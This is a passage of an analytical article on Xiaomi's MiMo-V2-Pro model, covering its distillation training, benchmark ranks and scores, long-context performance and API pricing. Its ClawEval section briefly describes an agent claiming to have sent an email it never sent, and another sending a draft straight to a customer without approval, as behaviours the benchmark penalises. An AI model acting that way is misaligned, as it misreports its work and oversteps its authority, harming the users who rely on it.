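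A mixture of experts makes reinforcement learning harder in another way. Xiaomi uses one program to generate the model's attempts and another to adjust its parameters. Small rounding differences between the programs can change which eight experts the router picks, so the training program may adjust experts that weren't used in the attempt. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi recorded the router's choices during each attempt and reused them in training.

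### Learning from several specialist models

Training a model to improve one skill can make it worse at another. Extra training in mathematics, for example, might harm its writing. Xiaomi addressed this in MiMo-V2-Flash with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate several others (the teachers). "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself, not only from the teachers' examples.

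Xiaomi started with a general model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, then trained separate teacher models for areas such as mathematics, programming, web search and safety. Finally, a student model attempted tasks from all these areas, and the teacher for each task's area scored every token the student generated.

The judgement compares two probabilities:

*reward for a token = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)*

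Suppose the student is solving an equation and writes "divide", a word it had given a probability of 20 per cent. If the mathematics teacher gives the word 60 per cent, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, and the student becomes more likely to write "divide" there. If the student had instead given it 50 per cent and the teacher 5 per cent, the reward would be log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the student would become less likely to write it.

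Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single score at the end of a task, so an agent that fails after 100 steps learns little about which step was wrong. A teacher gives feedback on every token, including the mistakes the student tends to make. Xiaomi also added the final score, so the student could learn from success as well as from the teacher.

Xiaomi compared the student before and after this training with the best teacher on 12 tests. For some of them, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version. These are seven of the results:

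| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
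| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student scored higher than the best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, though often by less than a point. On most of the tests where the student had originally been clearly worse than a specialist, it closed nearly all of the gap or surpassed the specialist. Because the student was a single model, users did not have to choose between a mathematics model and a programming model.

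Xiaomi writes that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains", but the company's results do not support this. On BrowseComp, the student gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points that separated it from its teacher. Its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points, so the training did not entirely prevent one skill from declining while others improved.

Xiaomi's launch page and release note for MiMo-V2-Pro do not mention multi-teacher distillation. The company says it used the method for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with the same three stages as for MiMo-V2-Flash. Since the models before and after MiMo-V2-Pro were trained this way, it probably was too, but Xiaomi has documented only the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for that model.

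## Benchmark ranks and scores

On 20 March, two days after the launch, Artificial Analysis gave MiMo-V2-Pro a score of 49 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) into one number. The score placed the model among the best Chinese models and some way behind the best American ones. Xiaomi's own comparisons, mostly on tests of agents and programming, placed it closer to the top.

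### What the Intelligence Index combined

Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of the index from January to June 2026. It had ten tests in four categories, and each category was worth a quarter of the score. The list below follows the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce office documents such as reports and spreadsheets |
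| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer fix a phone problem |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete 44 tasks by typing commands |
| Coding | SciCode | Write Python programs for scientific problems |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems |
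| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to guess |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason over long documents |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |

Artificial Analysis runs these tests itself, in English and with text only. The score is a weighted average of results from quite different tests, so 49 does not mean that the model answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. A score is useful only in comparison with others from the same version. According to VentureBeat, the best models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 came out in January. By late May the top score was 61.

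The average also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. A model that scored 70, 50, 50 and 26 in the four categories would average 49, the same as one that scored 49 in all of them, though a programmer and a physicist might choose differently between the two. Physics was hard for every model at the time, and GPT-5.2 led the CritPt table in January with only 11.5 per cent. A poor physics result therefore set a model apart from its rivals less than a poor coding result would have.

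Small differences between scores may not mean much either. Artificial Analysis estimated a margin of error of less than 1 per cent either way, based on repeated runs of certain models. Its March table gave Zhipu's GLM-5 a score of 50, GPT-5.2 Codex and MiMo-V2-Pro 49, and xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta 48. Small errors could have changed the order of these four, but not reversed MiMo-V2-Pro's eight-point lead over MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 41.

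### Eighth, tenth or seventh in the world

Xiaomi said at launch that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked eighth worldwide and second among Chinese models on the index. Artificial Analysis ranked it tenth. The Decoder reported it as seventh, but behind two Chinese models, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7. VentureBeat's launch report listed it as tenth in one part and eighth in another.

None of them explains the difference, but it may be due to timing. Xiaomi published its rank on 18 March and Artificial Analysis on 20 March, and two new entries with higher scores could have moved the model from eighth to tenth. MiniMax-M2.7 may have been one of them, since Xiaomi ranked its model second in China, with only one Chinese model ahead. But new entries can only lower a model's rank, so they cannot explain why The Decoder placed it seventh while counting one more Chinese model ahead of it than Xiaomi did.

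Different ways of counting could explain all three ranks. Many models can reason for a shorter or longer time before answering, and Artificial Analysis lists these settings as separate entries. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the version 4.0 table from 31 May, lists GPT-5.5 second, third and sixth, at three levels of effort, and Gemini 3.5 Flash eighth and ninth. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 is tenth in that table, but it would be seventh if each model counted only once, and Moonshot would be fifth if each company counted only once.

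Charts can also leave models out. Artificial Analysis' chart for a later Xiaomi model showed only 28 of 674 models by default, and Xiaomi illustrated its claim with a picture of the index. Artificial Analysis said the model placed tenth on its "overall leaderboard", which suggests the full list. Xiaomi probably counted from a shorter list, but this is a guess without copies of both lists from that week. The model's score was 49 whichever list was used.

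### GDPval-AA and the odds of winning

GDPval-AA is the test in the index that comes closest to ordinary office work. Its tasks come from OpenAI and cover 44 occupations. The model gets a command line and a web browser and must produce a finished document, such as a slide deck or a budget. Another AI model compares two models' work on the same task, without their names, and picks the better one. In March the judge was a single Google model, which Artificial Analysis replaced in June with a panel of three models from different companies.

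The results of these comparisons become Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, the expected win rate is:

*expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))*

MiMo-V2-Pro had a rating of 1426, 207 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1633. Under the standard Elo formula, that difference gives MiMo-V2-Pro an expected win rate of about 23 per cent against Sonnet 4.6.

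| Opponent | Rating | MiMo-V2-Pro's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1667 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1633 | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 1406 | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1283 | 69% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1209 | 78% |

The judge would thus prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6's document more than three times out of four. Against GLM-5, the next-best Chinese model in this comparison, MiMo-V2-Pro's win rate was only slightly above 50%. The win rates do not measure how often the work was good enough to use, because a judge has to pick a winner even between two poor reports.

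VentureBeat described the rating of 1426 as internal Xiaomi data that Artificial Analysis then verified. But the rating comes from Artificial Analysis itself, which makes it one of the stronger pieces of evidence about the model. It supports the claim that MiMo-V2-Pro was narrowly the best Chinese model at this kind of work in March, and counts against the claim that it matched Claude.

### What a 30 per cent hallucination rate means

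A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. MiMo-V2-Pro had a hallucination rate of 30 per cent on AA-Omniscience, down from 48 per cent for MiMo-V2-Flash. This rate is not the share of all answers that were false.

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model can decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined. MiMo-V2-Pro scored +5 on the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

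These two figures are enough to work out roughly what happened on all the questions. If *c* is the share of correct answers, then

*c − 0.30 × (1 − c) = 0.05*

which gives *c* = 0.27. The same definitions reproduce the results that VentureBeat reported in January for two other models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 27% | 22% | 51% | +5 |
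| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | +10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% | +13 |

MiMo-V2-Pro knew much less than the other two but guessed less often. Someone who asks it an obscure question about tax law is more likely to get no answer than a wrong one, which is an advantage when nobody checks the answers but less helpful to someone who needs one. Artificial Analysis attributed its score of +5 mainly to its low hallucination rate. GLM-5 scored +2, Kimi K2.5 scored −8 and Qwen3.5 scored −30, while newer versions of Claude Opus and Gemini Pro scored +14 and +33.

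The 18-point drop in the hallucination rate added about 1.1 points to the overall score, because the rate made up 6.25 per cent of the index. MiMo-V2-Pro's total was eight points above MiMo-V2-Flash's, so most of the gain came from the index's other components.

### ClawEval

Xiaomi emphasised two benchmarks built around OpenClaw and similar agents, and reported that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked third in the world on both. On the first, ClawEval, it scored 61.5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 66.3, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 50.0.

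*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger version of the benchmark, with 300 tasks. The agent works in a closed environment with simulated services such as an email system or a customer database. For each run, the software records the agent's steps, the requests that reached the services, and the state of the files at the end. An agent that reports sending an email without having sent it should therefore lose marks.

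The score for one attempt is:

*score = safety × (a × completion + b × robustness)*

The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1. Completion is the share of the job that the agent finished, and robustness is how well it recovered from failing tools. Safety multiplies everything else, so a safety score of 0 makes the whole score 0. For example, an agent asked to draft a refund email for a manager to approve could write a perfect email and still score 0 for sending it straight to the customer. Simple rules check things like forbidden actions, and a language model judges writing quality.

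An attempt passes if it scores above 0.75. Each model tries each task three times, and the strictest measure counts only tasks it passed all three times. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of passing a task would pass it three times in a row only about half the time.

Xiaomi did not say which measure its launch figures used. But its five different scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 104: 69 for the two Claude models, 64 for MiMo-V2-Pro, and 54, 52 and 50 for the others. So the figures are probably the share of tasks passed in an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark. In that case, MiMo-V2-Pro was five tasks behind Claude Opus 4.6.

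Ye and colleagues later tested MiMo-V2-Pro alongside 13 other models. The table uses the 199 tasks that did not require image or video input.

| Model | Xiaomi's launch figure | Later test, passed all three times | Later test, passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.3 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 60.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 57.8 | 82.9 |
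| MiMo-V2-Pro | 61.5 | 57.8 | 76.4 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | | 55.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | | |

MiMo-V2-Pro was still the best Chinese model, one point ahead of Qwen3.5. The gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had grown from about 5 points to almost 13. MiMo-V2-Pro did best in simulated consultations, where the agent has to ask a client good questions before giving advice. Its average score was 81.0, second to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 81.9.

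The published results do not cover MiMo-V2-Pro's behaviour when tools fail. Ye and colleagues ran their main test without deliberate faults, which gives every model full marks for robustness. They then made tools fail at random for three other models. Those models could still complete most of the tasks at least once, but the share they completed three times out of three fell by up to 24 percentage points. Xiaomi's claim that MiMo-V2-Pro's tool calls had become much more stable is therefore still untested with failing tools, where stability would matter most.

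ClawEval is also less independent of Xiaomi than its paper's listed affiliations, Peking University and the University of Hong Kong, suggest. The project leader, Lei Li, lists on his CV a post in Xiaomi's core language model team since January 2025 and a leading part in MiMo-VL, an earlier Xiaomi model that reads images. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* also names Li as a core contributor. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists a core contributor with the same name as Bowen Ye, the ClawEval paper's first author.

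The person who led ClawEval was on Xiaomi's staff, which readers of the launch page had no way to know, so the benchmark is not an outside check in the same way as GDPval-AA. That does not make the results wrong. The tasks and code are public, so others can repeat the test, and the paper's figures are less favorable to MiMo-V2-Pro than Xiaomi's were.

### PinchBench and the score of 84.0

PinchBench comes from Kilo Code, which makes coding tools and was one of the five partners that offered MiMo-V2-Pro free for a week. According to Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, the first version had 23 tasks for an OpenClaw agent, such as creating a calendar file, sorting a batch of emails by urgency, and summarising a PDF in simple language. The easiest task is responding to a greeting. Programs check the results that have a definite answer, and Claude Opus judges the rest.

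Xiaomi reported 81.0 for MiMo-V2-Pro, 81.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 79.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 77.0 for GPT-5.2. (The text of The Decoder's article mislabels the figures for MiMo-V2-Pro, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 as ClawEval results, but the chart above them is labeled correctly.) The benchmark has 23 tasks, so the half-point difference between MiMo-V2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 equals about a ninth of one task, which is too small to show that either model was better.

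Some accounts of the launch give MiMo-V2-Pro a score of 84.0. This was probably its best run, and 81.0 its average. Xiaomi's chart is labelled "avg.", and PinchBench publishes both a model's best score and its average over many runs. In late March, Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench* listed both for six models, including GPT-5.4 (best 90.5, average 81.6) and Claude Opus 4.6 (best 87.4, average 82.3).

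The gap between MiMo-V2-Pro's two figures is 3 points, while the six models in Wizwand's list have gaps of 5 to 11. This may be because the model was new. A best score can only rise as people submit more runs, so a model with few runs will usually have a small gap. The 84.0 could also belong to Hunter Alpha, because the ranking in Xiaomi's release note listed the test build under that code name. Nobody involved has confirmed either explanation. Either way, comparing 84.0 with other models' averages would wrongly put MiMo-V2-Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

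MiMo-V2-Pro's score of 81.0 comes from the first version of PinchBench. Kilo Code's own *PinchBench 2.0 is here* describes serious faults in that version. An agent could top the table by completing a single easy task, because the ranking ignored how many tasks it had attempted. At least one task was nearly impossible. The software sometimes began grading before the record of a run was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. The new version has 148 tasks and shows how much a model's results vary.

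### Did Xiaomi tune the model for these tests?

A company can raise a score by training its model on a benchmark's tasks, or on close imitations of them. The model then does better on the benchmark than on other work. PinchBench and ClawEval both publish their tasks, and Ye and colleagues list this kind of training as a risk for their own benchmark.

A model tuned to the earlier tasks would be expected to fall on ClawEval, as MiMo-V2-Pro did. The new consultations do not explain the fall, since the model was almost 14 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the other tasks alone. But the new tasks may have been harder in ways that suited Claude, and the earlier measure may have been more lenient. Xiaomi also trained the model to work in many agent frameworks, which would improve its results on such tests without cheating.

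MiMo-V2-Pro beat most of its Chinese rivals on Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests, which Xiaomi did not run, so its ability was not confined to the two OpenClaw benchmarks. Xiaomi wrote on its launch page that it optimised training "around real user experience", which describes its aims but does not reveal what was in the training data. The published evidence neither proves nor rules out some tuning for the OpenClaw tests.

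### The claim to surpass Claude Sonnet 4.6

Xiaomi's launch page states that the model's coding ability "surpasses Claude 4.6 Sonnet", but MiMo-V2-Pro scored slightly lower than Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding test. The Decoder reported that MiMo-V2-Pro solved 78.0 per cent of the test's 500 problems, which are taken from real software projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 79.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8 per cent. The difference between MiMo-V2-Pro and Sonnet is eight problems, which is small enough to call the two models roughly equal on this test.

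Xiaomi was more careful in its release note. It claimed that the model's "overall hands-on experience" surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on benchmarks for coding, agents and tool use, it placed the model in a tier with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were all older. The claim about experience rests on the testers' comments and the opinions of Xiaomi's own engineers, and others can't check either.

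VentureBeat reports that MiMo-V2-Pro scored 86.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, but gives no score for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure is weak evidence because it does not appear in the text of Xiaomi's announcements. Aigazine reported that MiMo-V2-Pro had a rating of 1436 on Code Arena, where people vote on websites built by AI models. This put Xiaomi sixth among AI companies, ahead of Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI. Anthropic's best model had 1548, so by the same formula as before, people would prefer MiMo-V2-Pro's website to that model's about 34 per cent of the time.

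MiMo-V2-Pro was a strong coding model by these measures, but it did not beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in any published comparison on coding tasks. Some programmers may well have preferred it anyway. It scored 1.8 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on PinchBench, but most of those tasks are office work.

### A million tokens in theory and in practice

A model that accepts a million tokens may still be unable to find and combine the information needed for a task.

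GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, measures this ability. It fills the prompt with a list of connections between points, which together form a graph, and then asks about them. A tiny version might have six connections:

A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D, C → E, E → F

The test has two kinds of question. One asks for a point's parents, meaning every point with an arrow leading directly to it. For example, the parents of D are B and C. The other asks which points are exactly a given number of steps from a starting point. For example, D and E are two steps from A. To find them, the model must first look up where A leads, then where B and C lead. If it overlooks the connection from A to C, it will also miss E.

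This is easy with six connections. The actual test replaces A and B with long strings of random letters and digits, so the model can't guess from meaning. The relevant connections may also be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. If each connection took 25 tokens, a million-token prompt would contain about 40,000 connections.

When Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro's successor in April, it published results for both models. MiMo-V2-Pro's scores fell rapidly past 128,000 tokens and were zero at a million.

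| Length of prompt | Model | Points at a given distance | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512,000 tokens | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 1 million tokens | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 1 million tokens | MiMo-V2-Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A perfect score is 1. The successor found parents fairly well even at half a million tokens but had more trouble with multi-step questions.

Xiaomi was promoting the new model, so it had a reason to make the older one look bad. Yet the result is more believable because it contradicts Xiaomi's own advertising from March, which said the million-token window could "comfortably support" demanding work in OpenClaw. A score of exactly zero on both kinds of question is strange. The model may have failed to answer in the required form at that length, but Xiaomi does not say whether it did.

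For the agent investigating the failing refunds, the decline would begin at about the 55th of its 100 requests. The agent might still fix the fault, since most programming steps depend on a few passages rather than the whole context. The length at which the model stops being useful depends on the task, because finding one clause in a long contract is easier than tracing connections through a graph. For work that combines many distant details, the safest assumption is that MiMo-V2-Pro's usable context was about an eighth of the advertised length.

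MiMo-V2.5-Pro uses the same kind of hybrid attention and did much better, so the improvement most likely came from Xiaomi's training, and the architecture is probably not the main cause of MiMo-V2-Pro's weaker results. Hunter Alpha was an even earlier build, so many of the people drawn to its million-token window may have been using a model that could not do much with most of it.

### The scores since March

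Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times since then. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests. Of the ten behind MiMo-V2-Pro's score, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt remain, both in newer versions. GDPval-AA is no longer in the index. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reset that test's scale to give human experts a rating of 1000, so MiMo-V2-Pro's March rating of 1426 can't be placed on it.

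MiMo-V2-Pro has no score on the new index and probably never will. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* marks the model as deprecated, lists no public API for it and recommends MiMo-V2.5-Pro. MiMo-V2-Pro, with a score of 49, had already fallen well down the rankings before the index changed. In the 31 May table, which still used version 4.0, tenth place required 54 points.

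A later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46 in September on version 4.3.2. This was lower than the earlier 49 because the tests had become harder, but the model ranked higher. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that the score made it the best open-weights model in the world, meaning the best whose parameters anyone can download. It tied with xAI's new Grok 4.7 and beat Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 41.

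## API prices and the cost of a task

At launch, MiMo-V2-Pro cost $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. In its release note, Xiaomi advertised this as one-fifth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison covers only the price per token. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails, so higher token use can offset much of the saving from a lower price.

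### The four charges

The provider charges the input price for the instructions and code in the refund agent's first request, and the output price for the model's reasoning and the command it writes. Output costs more because a model can process many prompt tokens at once but generates at most a few tokens at a time.

The second request repeats the first and adds a little more. The provider charges a much lower cache-read price for any repeated text still in its KV cache. Some providers also charge a cache-write price for storing text there.

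According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a cache write costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for a five-minute cache and twice the input price for a one-hour cache. A cache read costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models. A passage sent twice within five minutes therefore costs 1.35 times the input price with caching and twice without it, so caching saves money the first time the agent reuses the text. Xiaomi made cache writes free "temporarily", so new text cost only the ordinary $1.

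| Price per million tokens, March 2026 | MiMo-V2-Pro, up to 256,000 tokens | MiMo-V2-Pro, above 256,000 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $1.75 |
| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $15.00 | $25.00 | $14.00 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.175 |
| Cache write | Free | Free | $3.75 | $6.25 | Not listed |

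The GPT-5.2 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page. They agree with the input and output prices in VentureBeat's launch report.

### Was it one-fifth of Claude's price?

The next table gives MiMo-V2-Pro's prices as percentages of Claude's. If "one-fifth" were exactly right, every figure would be 20 per cent.

| Charge | Against Opus 4.6, up to 256,000 tokens | Against Sonnet 4.6, up to 256,000 | Against Opus 4.6, above 256,000 | Against Sonnet 4.6, above 256,000 |
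|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 20% | 33% | 40% | 67% |
| Output | 12% | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Cache read | 40% | 67% | 80% | 133% |

For shorter prompts, the claim that MiMo-V2-Pro cost one-fifth as much as Claude is right for Opus's input and Sonnet's output. But MiMo-V2-Pro cost about one-eighth as much as Opus for output, and one-third as much as Sonnet for input. Its price for cached text was never close to one-fifth of Claude's.

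The claim is much weaker for long prompts because Xiaomi's prices doubled above 256,000 tokens, while Anthropic's stayed the same. Anthropic had dropped its own surcharge only days earlier, in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. Willison (2026) noted the change on 13 March and was surprised, because Google and OpenAI still charged more for long prompts. Xiaomi's two tiers were therefore normal for the time, but they were a rather poor fit for a model advertised for its million-token window.

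Before any new input or output, a request with 250,000 cached tokens cost 5 cents on MiMo-V2-Pro and 7.5 cents on Sonnet 4.6. With 260,000 cached tokens, it cost 10.4 cents on MiMo-V2-Pro and 7.8 cents on Sonnet, assuming MiMo-V2-Pro's higher long-context price applied to the whole request. The refund agent would reach that higher price at its 120th request. heise's *Xiaomi's new AI model* quoted only the long-context prices of $2 and $6, so its German readers saw a smaller discount than the one Xiaomi advertised.

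MiMo-V2-Pro was not especially cheap for a Chinese model. VentureBeat listed GLM-5 at $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, Kimi K2.5 at $0.60 and $3.00, and MiniMax M2.7 at $0.30 and $1.20. The May version of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) lists the company's MiMo-V2-Flash at $0.10 and $0.30, a tenth of the new model's price.

### Two agent sessions

In this example, a moderate agent session uses 400,000 tokens of new input, 1.6 million tokens read from the cache and 50,000 tokens of output, with every request below 256,000 tokens. For the Claude models, all the new input counts as cache writes.

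| | MiMo-V2-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.40 | $0.70 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| Cache reads | $0.32 | $0.28 | $0.48 | $0.80 |
| Output | $0.15 | $0.70 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| Total | $0.87 | $1.68 | $2.73 | $4.55 |

For this session, MiMo-V2-Pro costs 19 per cent as much as Opus 4.6, so "one-fifth" is about right. But it costs almost a third as much as Sonnet 4.6 and about half as much as GPT-5.2. The comparison assumes that all four models need the same number of tokens, which is rarely true.

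The refund job has a different mix of tokens. Over 100 requests it sends 11.9 million prompt tokens, of which only 218,000 are new, and the model writes just 40,000. If the cache works perfectly, the job costs $2.67 on MiMo-V2-Pro, $2.99 on GPT-5.2, $4.92 on Sonnet 4.6 and $8.20 on Opus 4.6. Cache reads make up almost 90 per cent of the MiMo-V2-Pro cost, and Xiaomi's discount was smallest on cache reads. So the saving against Opus falls from four-fifths to two-thirds, and the saving against GPT-5.2 falls to about 11 per cent.

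Assuming a perfect cache is optimistic, since it means a hit rate of 98 per cent for this job. At Xiaomi's reported average of 93 per cent, the job would cost $3.17 on MiMo-V2-Pro and $11.74 on Opus 4.6. With no caching, it would cost about $12 on MiMo-V2-Pro.

### What the Intelligence Index cost to run

Artificial Analysis also reported that running all the tests in its Intelligence Index cost $348 for MiMo-V2-Pro, $2,304 for GPT-5.2 and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6. These totals fit VentureBeat's description of MiMo-V2-Pro as costing "around a seventh or sixth" as much as its American rivals.

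MiMo-V2-Pro generated 77 million output tokens in the run, which cost $231 at $3 per million. That leaves $117 for input, or about 117 million tokens at $1 per million. Roughly 70 million of the output tokens were reasoning, so reasoning accounted for about 60 per cent of the total cost.

GLM-5 scored one point higher on the index but used 109 million output tokens. At the price VentureBeat listed, its output alone would have cost $349, slightly more than MiMo-V2-Pro's whole run. GLM-5's output price was only 7 per cent higher, so most of the extra output cost came from its longer answers. Kimi K2.5 had the same output price as MiMo-V2-Pro and used 89 million output tokens, which would have cost $267.

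At Opus 4.6's prices, MiMo-V2-Pro's tokens would have cost about $2,510, almost exactly Opus's actual cost, so the gap between the two models was probably due to price per token. At GPT-5.2's prices, the same tokens would have cost about $1,280, so GPT-5.2 must have used many more tokens. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", the highest of its five reasoning settings. A developer who chose a lower setting would probably pay less and get somewhat worse answers.

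These estimates assume that the models read similar amounts of input and got no cache discount. The lack of a discount is plausible for March, since Artificial Analysis only began reporting cached input and its effect on cost in June.

On the index, MiMo-V2-Pro also had an unusually low ratio of input to output tokens, about 1.5 to 1 by the estimate above, compared with at least 16 to 1 in OpenRouter's snapshots. The index therefore gives output prices, where Xiaomi's discount was largest, much more weight than they have in agent work. "A seventh" is a reasonable guide for hard questions that need a lot of reasoning, but a third is closer for a long coding job like the refund example.

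### Failed attempts and human checking

The bill for running the index includes the questions a model got wrong. A developer also pays for failures, but usually has to try again until the job is done, and someone has to check each result. If the attempts are independent, the average cost of a finished job is:

*cost per finished job = (API cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) / success rate*

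This example uses the $0.87 and $4.55 sessions, with invented success rates and an invented wage. Suppose that MiMo-V2-Pro succeeds 60 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and that a programmer who costs $60 an hour checks every attempt.

| Checking time per attempt | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.45 | $6.50 |
| 10 minutes | $18.12 | $20.79 |
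| 30 minutes | $51.45 | $49.36 |

With automatic checks, such as a test suite that runs in seconds, the cheaper model costs much less overall even though it fails more often. Once checking takes more than about 21 minutes, the more reliable model is cheaper overall, and the API bill is a small part of the cost with either model. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that can't fix a fault on the first try will probably fail again on the second. Programmers also miss some mistakes, and a bad repair that refunds customers twice could cost far more than anything in the table.

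Token prices also leave out charges for tools. Outside China, Xiaomi charged $5 per thousand web searches, while Anthropic charges $10. At Xiaomi's price, 40 searches would add $0.20 to the $0.87 session, an increase of about 23%.

### Prices since the launch

MiMo-V2-Pro kept its launch prices for as long as Xiaomi sold it under that name. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, went into public beta in April at the same API prices. Xiaomi stopped charging subscribers extra for long contexts at that point, and a month later it did the same for users who paid by the token.

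On 27 May, Xiaomi cut the V2.5 models' prices permanently and abolished the long-context tier. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) advertised reductions of "up to 99%". The new prices for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, as LLM Reference (2026) lists them, show where that number came from:

| Price per million tokens | Before, up to 256,000 tokens | Before, above 256,000 | From 27 May | Reduction |
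|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.435 | 57% or 78% |
| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $0.87 | 71% or 86% |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.0036 | 98% or 99% |

For this model, only cached text in very long prompts became 99 per cent cheaper. Xiaomi attributed the cut to engineering, mainly its more efficient cache, which would explain why cached text fell in price the most. But the new rates also matched DeepSeek's, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026), so Xiaomi probably chose the exact figures in response to competition. Caixin saw a risk of a new price war in China while the industry was generally trying to charge more.

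The announcement did not include MiMo-V2-Pro, but from 1 June Xiaomi sent that model's requests to MiMo-V2.5-Pro and charged the lower prices, and on 30 June it retired the old name, according to its *Model Deprecation* page. After MiMo-V2.6-Pro came out on 21 September, Xiaomi redirected MiMo-V2.5-Pro's requests on 14 October and shut that model down a week later, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026).

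MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs the same as the model it replaced. The 18 November version of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) lists it at $0.435 for input, $0.87 for output and $0.0036 for cache reads. Cache writes are still free for a "limited time", eight months after the launch. Xiaomi now also offers batch processing at half price and an UltraSpeed version of the model at ten times the standard price.

At these prices, the moderate agent session costs 22 cents instead of 87. The cost of the refund job falls much further, from $2.67 to 17 cents, because nearly all its tokens come from the cache. Anthropic has also lowered its prices, but by less. The two jobs would cost $3.32 and $4.23 on Claude Opus 5.5. An Opus model used to cost about five times as much as Xiaomi's flagship for the first job and three times as much for the second, and it now costs about 15 and 25 times as much. For prompts of up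 to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 is cheaper than MiMo-V2.6-Pro for new input and output, but Anthropic recommends it for simple, high-volume work such as sorting and extracting text.

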